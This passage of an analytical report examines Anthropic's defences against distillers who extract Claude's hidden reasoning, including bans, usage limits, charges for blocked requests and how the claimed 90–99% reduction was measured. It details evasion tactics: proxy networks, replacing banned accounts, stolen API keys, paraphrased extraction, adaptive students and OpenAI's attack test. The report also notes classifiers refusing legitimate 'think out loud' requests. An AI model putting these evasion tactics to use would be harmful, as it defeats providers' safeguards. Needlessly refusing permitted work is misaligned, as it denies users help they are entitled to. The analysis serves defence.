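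Other companies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It hasn't listed these indicators, but in security work they usually include IP addresses and email domains. According to TechInformed, OpenAI described similar evasion in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, which accused DeepSeek of using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from. If a proxy network uses the same servers to reach both companies, either one can warn the other.

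### Why bans alone fail

许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. These bans are a small part of Anthropic's enforcement. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million accounts banned for violations of all kinds from July to December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. One proxy network alone ran more than 20,000 accounts, so tens of thousands of bans could represent only a few networks.

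How much a ban after two hours prevents depends on how fast the distiller works. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, its accounts could complete about 250,000 in two hours. Anthropic's threshold for a successful attack is about 10,000 transcripts. One transcript can take many exchanges, and the newer safeguards would keep the reasoning out of many of them, but a large campaign could still collect a lot before the ban. At the pace of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts, two hours would yield about 2,500 exchanges, but a campaign that slow is also harder to notice in that time. Anthropic can measure the delay before a ban only for accounts it eventually catches.

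When Anthropic bans an account, the network opens or buys another. Anthropic acknowledged in February that these networks have no single point of failure, and Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when it lost the first. Replacements can also be very cheap per request. An account that costs A and sends m requests before Anthropic bans it adds A/m to the cost of each. If an account costs $2 and runs at Alibaba's peak rate of about 850 exchanges per day, a ban after one day adds about a quarter of a cent per exchange. If the ban comes after two hours, the account has completed only about 71 exchanges, and the added cost is 2.8 cents each.

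The operator can also compare the accounts that Anthropic banned with those it didn't, guess which card issuer or prompt led to the bans, and change it in the next batch.

The stricter rule for new API accounts makes replacements for banned accounts less useful. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, the prefix check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, so a network that loses an older, exempt account can replace it only with a restricted one. If Anthropic banned 5% of a network's exempt accounts each week, about half would be gone after 14 weeks.

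The supply of exempt accounts will last longer if merchants registered some before the cutoff and kept them in reserve. Distillers could also buy accounts from their owners or steal access to them. Anthropic described an extortion case in which an attacker stole a company's AI API keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. That case did not involve distillation, but a distiller could also use a stolen key. Banning the account would then cut off the company that owned the key.

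### Usage limits

Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, according to 许. Blocked requests also count toward an account's ordinary rate limits, so each failed attempt leaves the distiller with less capacity for other requests.

If an account may send L requests a day and a share p of its extraction attempts succeed, it can collect at most p × L pieces of reasoning a day. With a limit of 1,000 requests and a success rate of 50%, one account could collect 500 a day and reach 10,000 within a 30-day month. If the success rate falls to 1%, the distiller needs 34 accounts to collect 10,000 in that time. If Anthropic then cuts the limit to 100, the distiller needs 334.

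A network of 20,000 accounts has far more than that. At a 1% success rate, 10,000 successes take a million attempts, which is 50 per account, or fewer than two a day over a month. Anthropic hasn't published how many attempts trigger the tighter limits, but two a day may be too few, especially if the network mixes them with ordinary customers' requests. The limits would work much better if Anthropic counted attempts across all the accounts it had linked, but it hasn't said whether it does.

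### Charging for blocked requests

许 reports that on 24 September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The change affects requests that a classifier stops before Claude writes anything. When a classifier interrupts an answer partway, the customer pays for the input and the output already sent, whatever the reason for the refusal.

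Anthropic says it charges for these early refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges only in categories where it has measured few false positives, and may change the list of categories as it takes new measurements.

| Reason for the refusal | Charge if Claude has written nothing |
|---|---|
| Asking Claude to reproduce its reasoning | Yes |
| Helping to develop a competing AI model | Yes |
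| Biological harm | Yes |
| Cyber harm | No |
| Other harms, or no named category | No |

Under its current rules, Anthropic doesn't charge for requests that its cyber safeguards stop at the start, so a laboratory that repeated Zhipu's attempt to harvest cybersecurity solutions from Fable would pay nothing for those requests.

The charge is meant to make each success cost more when fewer attempts succeed. If every attempt costs c and a share p succeeds, the distiller needs an average of 1/p attempts per success, so each success costs c/p. If p falls from 50% to 1%, the cost rises from 2c to 100c. These percentages are only an illustration, because Anthropic hasn't published its own values of p.

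This increase disappears if Anthropic doesn't charge for blocked requests. The distiller then pays only for the attempts that get through, so each success costs c even if the classifier blocks 99 others. Blocked attempts still take time and use up the distiller's rate limits.

The actual increase is smaller than c/p suggests, because a blocked request produces no output and the customer pays only for the input. With i for the price of the input and o for the price of the output, each success costs

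i/p + o

Suppose a distiller sends Opus 5.5 a conversation of 5,000 tokens and asks for a copy of its reasoning. The input costs 2 cents. If the attempt succeeds and Claude writes 2,000 tokens, the output costs another 4 cents. The table is based on the assumption that the classifier blocks every failed attempt before Claude writes anything.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Simple formula | Opus 5.5, blocks free | Opus 5.5, blocks charged |
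|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2c | $0.06 | $0.08 |
| 10% | 10c | $0.06 | $0.24 |
| 1% | 100c | $0.06 | $2.04 |
| 0.1% | 1,000c | $0.06 | $20.04 |

At a success rate of 1%, charging for blocked requests makes each success 34 times as expensive. Collecting 10,000 pieces of reasoning would cost $20,400 instead of $600. A hobbyist might give up at that price, but a company training a leading model would hardly notice it. A million pieces would cost about $2 million, and proxy networks' discounts could reduce that considerably. Operators who pay with stolen cards don't bear the charge at all.

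The charge may do more harm to networks that rely on free credit. The $5 credit on a new account would buy 83 successes at 6 cents each but only two at $2.04. To collect 10,000 successes with free credit alone, a network would need about 4,100 accounts at the higher price instead of 120. The stricter rule for returned reasoning would apply to all of these accounts because they would be new. Anthropic would also have many more sign-ups to check for shared phone numbers or email domains.

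### Identity, region and ownership

In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it called the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. It did not describe the new checks. Programs like these often offer free credit or wider access, which probably attracts people who don't qualify. The photo ID and selfie checks that Anthropic began in April also apply to some other users.

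A photo ID shows who opened an account, but someone else may use the account afterward, as happens when agents recruit people abroad to pass the check. Recruitment still makes accounts more expensive, which makes fast bans more effective. If an account costs $50 instead of $2, its price works out to about 70 cents per request when the ban comes after 71 requests, compared with 6 cents when it comes after 850.

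Anthropic also restricts access by location. Fortune (2026) says the February campaigns bypassed geofencing, the practice of allowing or refusing a connection based on where it appears to come from. A provider can compare a customer's IP address, phone number and payment card with its list of permitted countries. A transfer station passes these checks because they apply to the station's account, not to the laboratory behind it.

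A ban based only on location would not stop a Chinese company from signing up through an office in Singapore, so Anthropic also considers ownership. In September 2025, it barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't sell Claude. Anthropic can suspend or ban customers who break its regional policy, even if they use Claude for something harmless.

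To enforce the ownership rule, Anthropic has to know who owns each customer, which is fairly easy when a subsidiary uses its parent's name. But the shell company that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax had no obvious links to the laboratory, and a check of the company register would probably have found nothing wrong. Neither rule stops a laboratory from buying transcripts, as SenseTime did, because a buyer doesn't need an account.

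### Cloud platforms and resellers

Proxy networks also reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to it on their cloud platforms. These companies hold some of the evidence that could link accounts. For example, on 22 October 2026 Anthropic launched a version of its API that it runs itself but that customers reach through Google Cloud. Google controls access and handles the billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Google is therefore better placed than Anthropic to notice if twenty accounts pay with the same card.

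A network that loses its accounts with Anthropic may keep its accounts on a cloud platform until someone links the two sets of accounts, which is a practical reason for Anthropic to share indicators with cloud providers. Anthropic has closed some other gaps between platforms. The stricter rule for new accounts also applies on cloud platforms, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests on every platform, so distillers can't avoid the charge by switching.

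A legitimate reseller or routing service may send the requests of thousands of unrelated people through one account. If one of them is distilling Claude, Anthropic has to choose between tolerating it and cutting off everyone on the account.

On 20 October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a platform or reseller identify the end customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer without acting against the whole organization. A day later, it let resellers see which of their customers are restricted or banned. Some organizations can also receive automatic notices when a restriction begins or ends. The reseller can then investigate the customer or close any other accounts they hold.

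User profiles depend on the reseller knowing its customers and reporting them honestly. A transfer station could invent a new profile for each request, or split one laboratory's traffic among a thousand fake customers. An honest but careless reseller could let a banned customer return under another name. The profiles are therefore more useful for protecting the innocent customers of cooperative resellers than for exposing deliberately hidden networks. Anthropic launched them eight days after announcing the 90% to 99% reduction, so they can't have contributed to it.

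## How the 90% to 99% reduction was measured

Anthropic's percentage refers only to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted by Reuters. Anthropic says this number is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which is a reduction of 90% to 99%. According to Radar Digital, the result comes from Anthropic's own estimates of extraction on its platform, not an independent measurement.

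A 90% reduction lets out ten times as much reasoning as a 99% reduction. A laboratory that once needed three days to collect a training set would now need a month at 90% and ten months at 99%, by which time Anthropic would probably be selling a stronger model.

Neither Radar Digital nor 许 explains why the range is so wide. Anthropic may be unsure of the average, or the reduction may differ between models, campaigns or methods of extraction. If it differs, distillers have a reason to move to wherever it is smallest, which would push the overall reduction toward 90%.

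### What the estimate compares

Radar Digital notes that Anthropic introduced its safeguards at different times, but neither account gives the dates of the earlier period used for comparison. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) cites a March analysis of leaked Claude Code source code, which showed that Anthropic was already adding invented tool descriptions to some sessions and summarizing Claude's remarks between tool calls. The reduction was therefore probably measured against a Claude that already had some defenses.

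The choice of dates matters because harvesting is uneven. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day from May to July and peaked at nearly 3 million. If its traffic later fell to 160,000 a day, that would be a 90% reduction from the average but a 95% reduction from the peak. A count of reasoning tokens would have the same problem if extraction came in bursts. A company that adds safeguards during a burst will usually see a decline afterward even if the safeguards have no effect, because laboratories stop harvesting when they have enough data.

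Other events could also have reduced extraction. Some laboratories may have paused because of the publicity around the US advisory and Anthropic's threat report in September. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that pause would look like an effect of the safeguards.

Anthropic could separate these causes better by comparing new accounts on Opus 5.5, which have to pass the prefix check, with older accounts, which don't. Publicity should affect both groups, so a much larger drop among the new accounts would suggest that the check was responsible. The comparison would still be imperfect, since distillers who know the rule will prefer older accounts.

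It is also unclear which models the estimate includes. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had been on sale for only 20 and 14 days when Anthropic announced the result, so neither has a long earlier record for comparison. Older models such as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are not on the list of models with the new classifier. If distillers had been taking 60% of their reasoning from models on the list and 40% from older ones, a 98% drop on the listed models alone would reduce the total by only 59%. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes Claude on other companies' cloud platforms, which Anthropic may or may not count as its own platform.

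#### Who counts as a distiller

Radar Digital says the reasoning was extracted by parties that Anthropic had identified as responsible for distillation attacks. In February, Anthropic identified them from request metadata, infrastructure and timing. Neither report of the October result explains whether Anthropic used the same methods again, or whether it counted only named laboratories or every user account that tried to get hidden reasoning.

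Identifying extraction also takes time. Anthropic may have missed some of Alibaba's traffic in its first count in June. Investigators had months to study traffic from the spring and early summer but only days to study traffic from early October, so recent extraction can look lower than it was until they catch up.

#### What counts as extracted reasoning

Anthropic could count the tokens of the original reasoning that reappear in Claude's answers. This works well for exact copies. But if Claude reasons for 2,000 tokens and a disguised request gets a 600-token account of that reasoning in French, the right count is less obvious. The count could be zero if only exact copies count, 600 if Anthropic counts the tokens Claude wrote, or 2,000 if it counts the reasoning Claude revealed.

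Neither 许 nor Radar Digital describes Anthropic's counting method. A count of exact copies, for example, would fall to zero if every distiller switched to paraphrases, even though the distillers would still have useful training data.

### Extraction that Anthropic does not detect

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If it detects a share d of the total, the true amount is the observed amount divided by d. The true reduction is then

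true reduction = 1 − (after / d_after) / (before / d_before)

where "before" and "after" are the observed amounts. Suppose observed extraction falls from 100 units to 2, which looks like a 98% reduction. If Anthropic detected 80% of extraction before, the true amount was 125. If it now detects only 20%, the true amount is 10. The true reduction is 1 − 10/125, or 92%, and four times as much reasoning is getting out as the observed percentage suggests.

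If d is the same in both periods, it cancels out, even if Anthropic misses most extraction. A change in d matters much more for a reported reduction of 90% than for one of 99%.

| Share of extraction that Anthropic detects | True reduction if it observes 90% | True reduction if it observes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 95% | 99.5% |
| Stays the same | 90% | 99% |
| Falls by half | 80% | 98% |
| Falls to a quarter | 60% | 96% |
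| Falls to a tenth | 0% | 90% |

Enforcement can lower the share of extraction that Anthropic detects (d) by removing the distillers who are easiest to detect. If two laboratories each extract 50 units and Anthropic detects and stops only one of them, observed extraction drops from 50 units to zero, while actual extraction drops from 100 to 50. The remaining laboratory may also learn from the other's ban and hide more carefully.

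But d could have risen. Anthropic has been improving its detection tools and sharing information with other companies, and an extraction classifier may flag attempts that would have gone unnoticed in the spring. In that case, the true reduction is larger than the announced one. Neither 许 nor Radar Digital estimates d for either period, so outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger.

The reported reduction could also overstate the real one if Anthropic counts extraction with the same classifier that blocks it, because an attempt that fooled the classifier would succeed and go uncounted. A separate check that compares answers with the original reasoning would catch some of these cases.

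#### Estimating the missing share

Anthropic could estimate d by running mock campaigns from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many its investigators find. Those campaigns would cover only the methods its staff had thought of.

Another standard approach uses two detection methods and compares their results. Imagine that one method looks at payments and servers and finds 400 distillers' accounts, while another looks at the text of prompts and finds 300, with 240 accounts on both lists. The payment method found 240 of the 300 accounts on the prompt list, or 80%. If it finds 80% of all distillers' accounts, the total is

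400 × 300 / 240 = 500

The two lists together contain 460 different accounts, so about 40 remain undetected. This calculation assumes that the methods work independently. A careful operator who hides payment links probably also varies the prompts. Such accounts will be missing from both lists more often than the formula predicts, so the estimate of 40 would be too low.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

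Anthropic describes the result in more than one way. Its post opens by referring to the amount of data harvested, while the description attached to the page refers to a reduction of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation". The summary above the Reuters story refers to fewer "extraction attempts". The number of reasoning tokens harvested, the total amount of data harvested, the number of attacks and the student model's ability can change by very different amounts.

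In a hypothetical campaign, a distiller records 1,000 programming sessions a day. From each session, it extracts 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and collects 3,000 tokens of visible answers and code. The table shows what happens if new safeguards stop 99% of the reasoning and nothing else changes.

| Quantity | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens per day | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 99% |
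| All harvested tokens per day | 5,000,000 | 3,020,000 | 40% |
| Campaigns | 1 | 1 | None |
| Student's ability | Depends on training | Depends on training | Unknown |

In practice, bans would also reduce the visible data, and a lab that wanted only the reasoning might give up. Attempts could even increase, because a distiller whose requests mostly fail has to send more of them to get the same amount of data.

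The percentage also covers only new extraction. Laboratories still have the reasoning they collected in the spring and can keep training on it. Anthropic can't take it back, though it loses value as newer Claude models come out.

### Why ability falls less than the token count

Training data usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the number of transcripts raises a student model's score by 5 points, and that a million transcripts raise it by 30 points in total. A 99% cut would leave 10,000 transcripts and lower the score by 10 points, so the student would keep two thirds of its gain.

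Even after a 90% to 99% cut, a large campaign could keep enough data to succeed. Anthropic's threshold for a successful attack is roughly 10,000 transcripts. If each transcript took 100 exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would make about 1.5 million transcripts. A 90% cut would leave about 150,000 of them, and a 99% cut about 15,000, which is still above the threshold. Many of those exchanges served other purposes, so the true number of transcripts could be much lower. For a small campaign, a 99% cut could easily leave too few transcripts to be useful.

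A distiller can also use substitutes for the exact reasoning. In Anthropic's experiment, training on summaries instead lowered the student's score on SWE-bench Verified by only 8.6 points. OpenAI's November experiment gives similar evidence for cybersecurity. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports the scores. Both students started from the same model. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test.

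| Test and stage of training | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from the condition that let the students write the most, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. Before reinforcement learning, the student that had seen no exact reasoning got 11% of the other student's score on SEC-bench Pro. After reinforcement learning, it got 80% of the other student's score on SEC-bench Pro and 73% on ExploitBench.

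On ExploitBench, though, the gap grew from 6.4 points to 9.8. But with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher there after reinforcement learning, 18.0% to 13.6%. OpenAI concludes that protecting the full reasoning limits the transfer of ability. The results support that for students with a large thinking budget, but they also show that the loss of ability is far smaller than the loss of exact reasoning.

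Javaheri and colleagues found an even smaller lasting difference in math, where reinforcement learning almost eliminated the advantage of full reasoning. The student's measured ability therefore depends on when it is tested, and the token count depends on what the company can detect.

### Testing defenses against distillers who adapt

The results of laboratory tests of distillation defenses also depend on how hard the imagined distiller tries. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, argue that a tester should specify how many requests the distiller can send, how many different problems it has to ask about, and what the API allows it to do.

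To show why this matters, they retested antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's text. They used 5,231 problems from GSM8K, a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. In the original evaluation, the distiller could make one request per problem and was assumed to train on whatever the teacher returned. Under those conditions, the defense reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% at a setting that reduced the teacher's by 20%.

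The ETH researchers then gave the distiller a few more options. Cleaning the collected text in simple ways recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without any more requests. When the distiller could send at least twice as many requests as it had problems, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest of five settings. When the distiller could also use one more API feature, which recent Claude models no longer offer, the student recovered almost completely at all five settings with the larger request budgets. Depending on the assumptions, the same defense could appear to reduce the student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few percent.

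Libon and colleagues propose a fairer minimum for the number of requests a test should allow the distiller. A defense that makes the teacher less accurate also forces honest customers to ask again when an answer is wrong. If customers need an average of two requests per correct answer, the test should allow the distiller at least two requests per problem.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), from a Stanford-led team, examines what distillers can do without sending more requests. It treats defense as a contest in which the teacher alters its text to make it less useful to the student, while keeping it good enough for customers. Earlier tests used a passive student that gave every transcript equal weight. The adaptive student in this paper gave more weight to the transcripts that helped it most with the final task and largely ignored repetitive or meaningless ones.

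On GSM8K and MATH, adaptation raised students' accuracy against leading defenses by roughly 50% in relative terms, so a student that scored 30% in a passive test would score about 45%. Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound, because a real distiller could also send new requests or use other tricks.

The stronger test, which used an adaptive student, also considerably narrowed one defense's advantage over a simpler one that the team designed. The first defense increased the time the teacher needed on GSM8K to 2.9 times the normal amount, while the simpler one increased it to about 1.6 times.

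Both studies used small models and math problems, and tested defenses that alter the teacher's text. Anthropic's new safeguards mainly withhold reasoning, so neither study's results can be used to correct the 90% to 99% estimate. The studies do identify two weaknesses in using it to predict future losses.

The measured reduction depends partly on how much distillers were willing to spend at the time. If 1% of their attempts succeed and they double the number of attempts, they get twice as much reasoning, unless Anthropic bans them sooner. The reduction is also measured in tokens, which doesn't account for some reasoning being more useful for training than the rest. If the best tenth of transcripts provides half the training benefit, a distiller who loses 90% of its transcripts but keeps the best ones loses only half the benefit. If it kept a random tenth instead, it would lose about 90%.

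### OpenAI's later test

OpenAI's November report includes a test in which AI models played the attackers, so its measurement doesn't depend on catching real distillers. The models adapted their methods to the target's responses, using only the information an outside user would have. The table gives the average success rates of six kinds of attacker, as reported by 日本時事新聞.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
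|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

For an earlier question, the success rate fell by 99.6%, and the average number of attempts per success rose from about two to 500. For the current question, the success rate fell by 96%, and the average rose from four or five attempts to about 111. The second kind of request deserves more attention because it is now more than four times as likely to succeed as the first.

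These results are useful because OpenAI knows how many attacks it launched, so no undetected attacks can distort the success rate. But the rate is only one part of the amount that distillers obtain:

reasoning tokens extracted = attempts × share that succeed × tokens per success

If distillers responded to the drop in success rate from 54.0% to 0.2% by making ten times as many attempts, extraction would fall by about 96% instead of 99.6%, assuming the same number of tokens per success. Anthropic's estimate covers the total amount extracted, including the effects of bans and of distillers giving up. That total is closer to what matters in practice than the success rate is, but it is harder to measure.

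The number of attempts alone doesn't show how much data a campaign obtained. In one campaign OpenAI described, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July, but that count includes failed attempts.

The test wasn't independent, since OpenAI chose the attackers and ran it, and the two columns compare different models as well as different safeguards. The 0.2% average could also include a much more successful kind of attacker. If five of the six kinds never succeeded and each made the same number of attempts, the sixth would have succeeded 1.2% of the time, and a real distiller would copy that one. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's report also lacks a false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many legitimate requests the updated safeguards block.

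### How long the reduction might last

Anthropic describes its evidence as early and, according to Radar Digital, doesn't know how long the results will last. The company edited its post on 17 October but left the estimate unchanged.

When Anthropic reported the result, distillers had faced all the announced safeguards together for only two weeks. The last one, a rule that ties reasoning to one account, arrived with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September.

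Anthropic says it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt, but it can only report on attempts it has noticed, and the most sophisticated ones would be the hardest to notice. Distillers could also need weeks or months to find a way around several new defenses, so two weeks of low extraction could be the start of a lasting reduction or a pause while they work on new methods.

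## What the safeguards cost legitimate developers and Anthropic

According to 许, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards require some developers to update their software, and that customers still pay for the legitimate requests the classifier occasionally blocks. Anthropic also gave up some revenue.

### Software that edits its own history

Many legitimate programs change the earlier part of a conversation, which makes returned thinking blocks fail the prefix check. Suppose a company's assistant includes the current date in the system prompt and updates it with every request. A customer starts a conversation at 11:50 p.m. on 13 November and sends another message at 12:05. The date in the system prompt is now 14 November, which doesn't match the date Claude saw when it wrote its earlier reasoning, so on an affected account the API rejects the request. A developer who tested the assistant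 only during the day would not have seen this error.

Anthropic offers a replacement for each of the common habits that cause this problem.

| What the program does | Supported replacement |
|---|---|
| Updates a date or instruction in the system prompt | Add a new system message at the end of the conversation |
| Inserts a reminder for one turn, then deletes it | Send a system message that applies to one turn only |
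| Shortens old tool results to save space | Let Anthropic's server trim them, which it calls context editing |
| Replaces old messages with its own summary | Let Anthropic's server write the summary, which it calls compaction |
| Adds or removes tools midway | Leave the original list alone and announce the change in a system message |

Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains the replacements for system prompts and tools. Claude follows the later of two conflicting system instructions, so a message with the new date overrides the old date. The developer lists every known tool at the start and can hide some until a later message makes them available. A later message can also include the full definition of a tool that didn't exist at the start.

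Anthropic thinks the most common reason integrations need changes is probably that they summarize their own old messages. Anthropic's server-side summarization can keep the most recent messages word for word and prepare the summary in the background while Claude works.

The replacements also have complications. Some Claude models don't accept system messages mid-conversation, so a program has to leave them out when it switches to one of those models. If it then switches back to the first model without restoring them, Anthropic counts the omission as a change and may reject the request. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may also ignore a system message placed right after a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to distrust instructions that arrive with tool output. Compaction and tool changes are still in beta.

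Since 2 November, developers have also been able to test message threads, which store the conversation on Anthropic's server so that the program sends only new messages. This should prevent accidental edits, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a customer who takes a longer break still depends on the program's own copy of the history.

Adapting code to the check is probably a modest amount of work for most developers. Anthropic provides a prompt that has Claude Code search a customer's software for edits that would fail it. New models also often break old code for other reasons. Anthropic's release notes list five ways code written for Sonnet 5 can fail on Sonnet 5.5, including the limits on thinking blocks. The work is harder for a small team whose product depends on its own method of managing long conversations.

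Some developers will also save money by making the change. Anthropic's prompt caching lets the API reuse its earlier processing of a conversation as long as the beginning stays exactly the same. On Sonnet 5.5, reading a 100,000-token history costs 20 cents at full price and 1 cent from the cache, excluding the charge for storing it. Changing the date in the system prompt loses that discount for the whole history, even on an account exempt from the prefix check.

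### Why a tool can work for its author and fail for customers

Many developers publish tools that customers run with their own Claude accounts. If a developer's account dates from 2025 and the tool uses Opus 5.5, the API doesn't enforce the prefix check on the developer's requests. A customer who opened an account in October can run the same tool and get a 400 error mid-conversation.

The first request usually succeeds because it contains no earlier reasoning to check. The error appears later, once Claude has written a thinking block and the tool has changed something that precedes it in the conversation. The tool's author may then repeat the customer's steps without seeing the error and look for a fault in the customer's setup.

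The tool's author can reproduce the error with a newer account, or test the tool on Fable 5.2, which checks every account. A service that sends all its customers' requests through the author's own account doesn't have this mismatch, because only that account's age matters.

### An error or a larger bill

Returning a 400 error when a request fails the check stops the customer's work but reveals the fault. Dropping the failing blocks instead keeps the conversation going, but Claude may have to repeat an investigation it has already finished.

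Repeating the work is expensive because customers pay the output price for new reasoning but the lower input price for reasoning they send back. On Sonnet 5.5, 4,000 tokens of reasoning cost 4 cents to generate. Sending them back costs another 0.8 cents, or 0.04 cents if they are read from the cache. If the reasoning is lost and Claude has to write all of it again, the customer pays another 4 cents.

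Claude may need to repeat only part of the reasoning. With s for that share, dropping the block costs more on that request when

s × output price > input price

Output costs five times as much as input on all the models priced in this report, so dropping Claude's old reasoning costs more than keeping it once Claude has to redo over 20% of it. With Sonnet 5.5's cache discount, that threshold would be 1%. Dropping the reasoning can save money when the next request is simple, such as translating a comment, because Claude may not need it.

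Claude loses more reasoning the more often the program edits the prompt. If the prompt includes the date, the edit invalidates Claude's earlier reasoning once a day, and the reasoning Claude does after that will match the new prompt. If the prompt includes the time to the minute, almost every request can invalidate the earlier reasoning. Claude then has to solve each step of a long task with little or none of its previous reasoning.

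Fixing the program doesn't repair the conversations it has already altered. Anthropic tells developers to have the API drop the failing reasoning blocks on every later request, or to delete the first failing block and all the reasoning after it. A company with thousands of saved conversations may have to do this for many of them. Users who switch accounts during a Claude Code session can also lose reasoning, so the next response is slower and uses more tokens.

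### Paying for a blocked request

A single mistaken block usually costs the customer little. If the classifier blocks a 2,000-token request to Opus 5.5 before Claude writes anything, the customer pays 0.8 cents. The same mistake in a 200,000-token conversation on Fable 5.1 costs $2 at the full input price.

A faulty instruction in an automated program costs more. If the program sends 10,000 requests of 2,000 tokens a day to Opus 5.5 and every one triggers a block, its owner pays $80 a day for blocked requests. The interruption in service may cost more than that, especially if the owner first learns of the refusals from customers.

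Developers who tell Claude to "think out loud" for ordinary reasons risk refusals. A math tutoring service, for example, might tell Claude to write down everything it considers before answering, so that students can follow the method. Anthropic's guide to thinking warns that requests for Claude's internal reasoning in its response might be refused on Fable 5.2 and five other models. Asking for a worked solution should be safer, because Anthropic still allows requests for explanations.

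User reports of these refusals are poorly documented. The best evidence that they happen is Anthropic's advice to developers, which lists such instructions among the common causes. But neither that advice nor 许's article identifies an affected customer or includes a count. A useful report would include the full prompt, the model and the refusal category, because Claude also refuses requests for other reasons. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell whether the problem affects a few old prompts or many products.

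Charging for blocked requests also gives Anthropic less financial reason to correct the classifier. When blocked requests were free, each mistaken block cost Anthropic a sale, but now it collects the input charge even when the block is wrong. Anthropic says it charges only where it has measured few false positives, but customers have to rely on its measurements.

### Reasoning that customers pay for but can't read

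Some developers object that they pay for reasoning they aren't allowed to see. If Claude Opus 5.5 writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the customer pays 9 cents, 8 of them for the reasoning. The customer receives at most a summary of that reasoning, so they can't check the number of tokens billed by counting those in the response.

Customers can't always avoid this charge, because they can't turn thinking off on Opus 5.5 or any of the Fable models. Claude may still skip thinking for simple requests, and lowering the effort setting usually makes it think less.

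The second part of the objection concerns audits, because the owner of an automated assistant that deletes the wrong files may want to know why it did so. In June 2026, McCanna warned developers that Claude Code's local records contain no readable reasoning, and that they should know this before promising anyone an audit trail. A developer can still record Claude's inputs, outputs and actions. These records show that Claude deleted the files, and often what it had read beforehand, but they may not show which alternatives it considered.

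Saving the encrypted blocks doesn't solve this problem, because neither the customer nor an outside auditor can decrypt them.

A summary is a weaker record than the original reasoning, and the Claude model that did the reasoning never sees the summary. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but an investigator may need an idea that seemed minor at the time. McCanna compares summarizing to converting an image into a format that loses some of its data.

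Claude's full reasoning would give an auditor more to check against its actions and help developers find out why a prompt fails. It would be imperfect evidence, though, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer.

Anthropic says that hiding Claude's full reasoning prevents misuse without making Claude less capable. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Extended thinking*, gave this explanation for the Claude 4 models, and the company still uses it. Omitting the summary as well lets an answer start sooner but doesn't reduce the bill. To help people follow Claude's work, Anthropic offers summaries and, in beta, short progress updates between tool calls. These updates are also summarized, and Claude can skip them.

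McCanna wrote that access to the original text requires an enterprise agreement. According to Anthropic's current guide, no display setting returns it, which doesn't rule out access through a separate agreement. Neither source gives a price or specifies which customers qualify, so a small developer can't count on getting access.

This objection applies mostly to older restrictions, since summaries replaced the full reasoning long before the October announcement. The newer safeguards block other ways of reading that reasoning, including some that an honest auditor might have wanted to use. Anthropic could give approved auditors the full reasoning without showing it to every customer, but it would have to verify the auditors and protect the text they receive.

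### The revenue Anthropic gives up

According to 许, Anthropic says it has lost meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' paid traffic. The refused traffic amounts to trillions of tokens, but 许 gives no dollar figure, exact token count or period.

At list prices for Anthropic's current models from Sonnet 5.5 up to Fable 5.1, a trillion tokens would bring in between $2 million, if they were all Sonnet input, and $50 million, if they were all Fable output. Three trillion tokens on Opus 5.5, nine tenths of them input, would bring in about $17 million. Caching would reduce this, and a larger share of output would increase it.

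Anthropic loses less profit than revenue because it doesn't pay for the computing needed to answer refused requests. If its computers are busy, it can use that capacity for other customers. Some distillers pay with stolen cards, so Anthropic might not have kept all the money. But banning a proxy network also cuts off customers who pay the network for ordinary help with programming or writing.

Anthropic argues that the industry's incentives favor doing nothing. A company that blocks distillers has to build the defenses, deal with complaints from legitimate customers and lose revenue from the paying users it turns away. If only one company acts, distillers can move to a competitor's less protected model, as Zhipu did when Fable's cyber safeguards hindered it.

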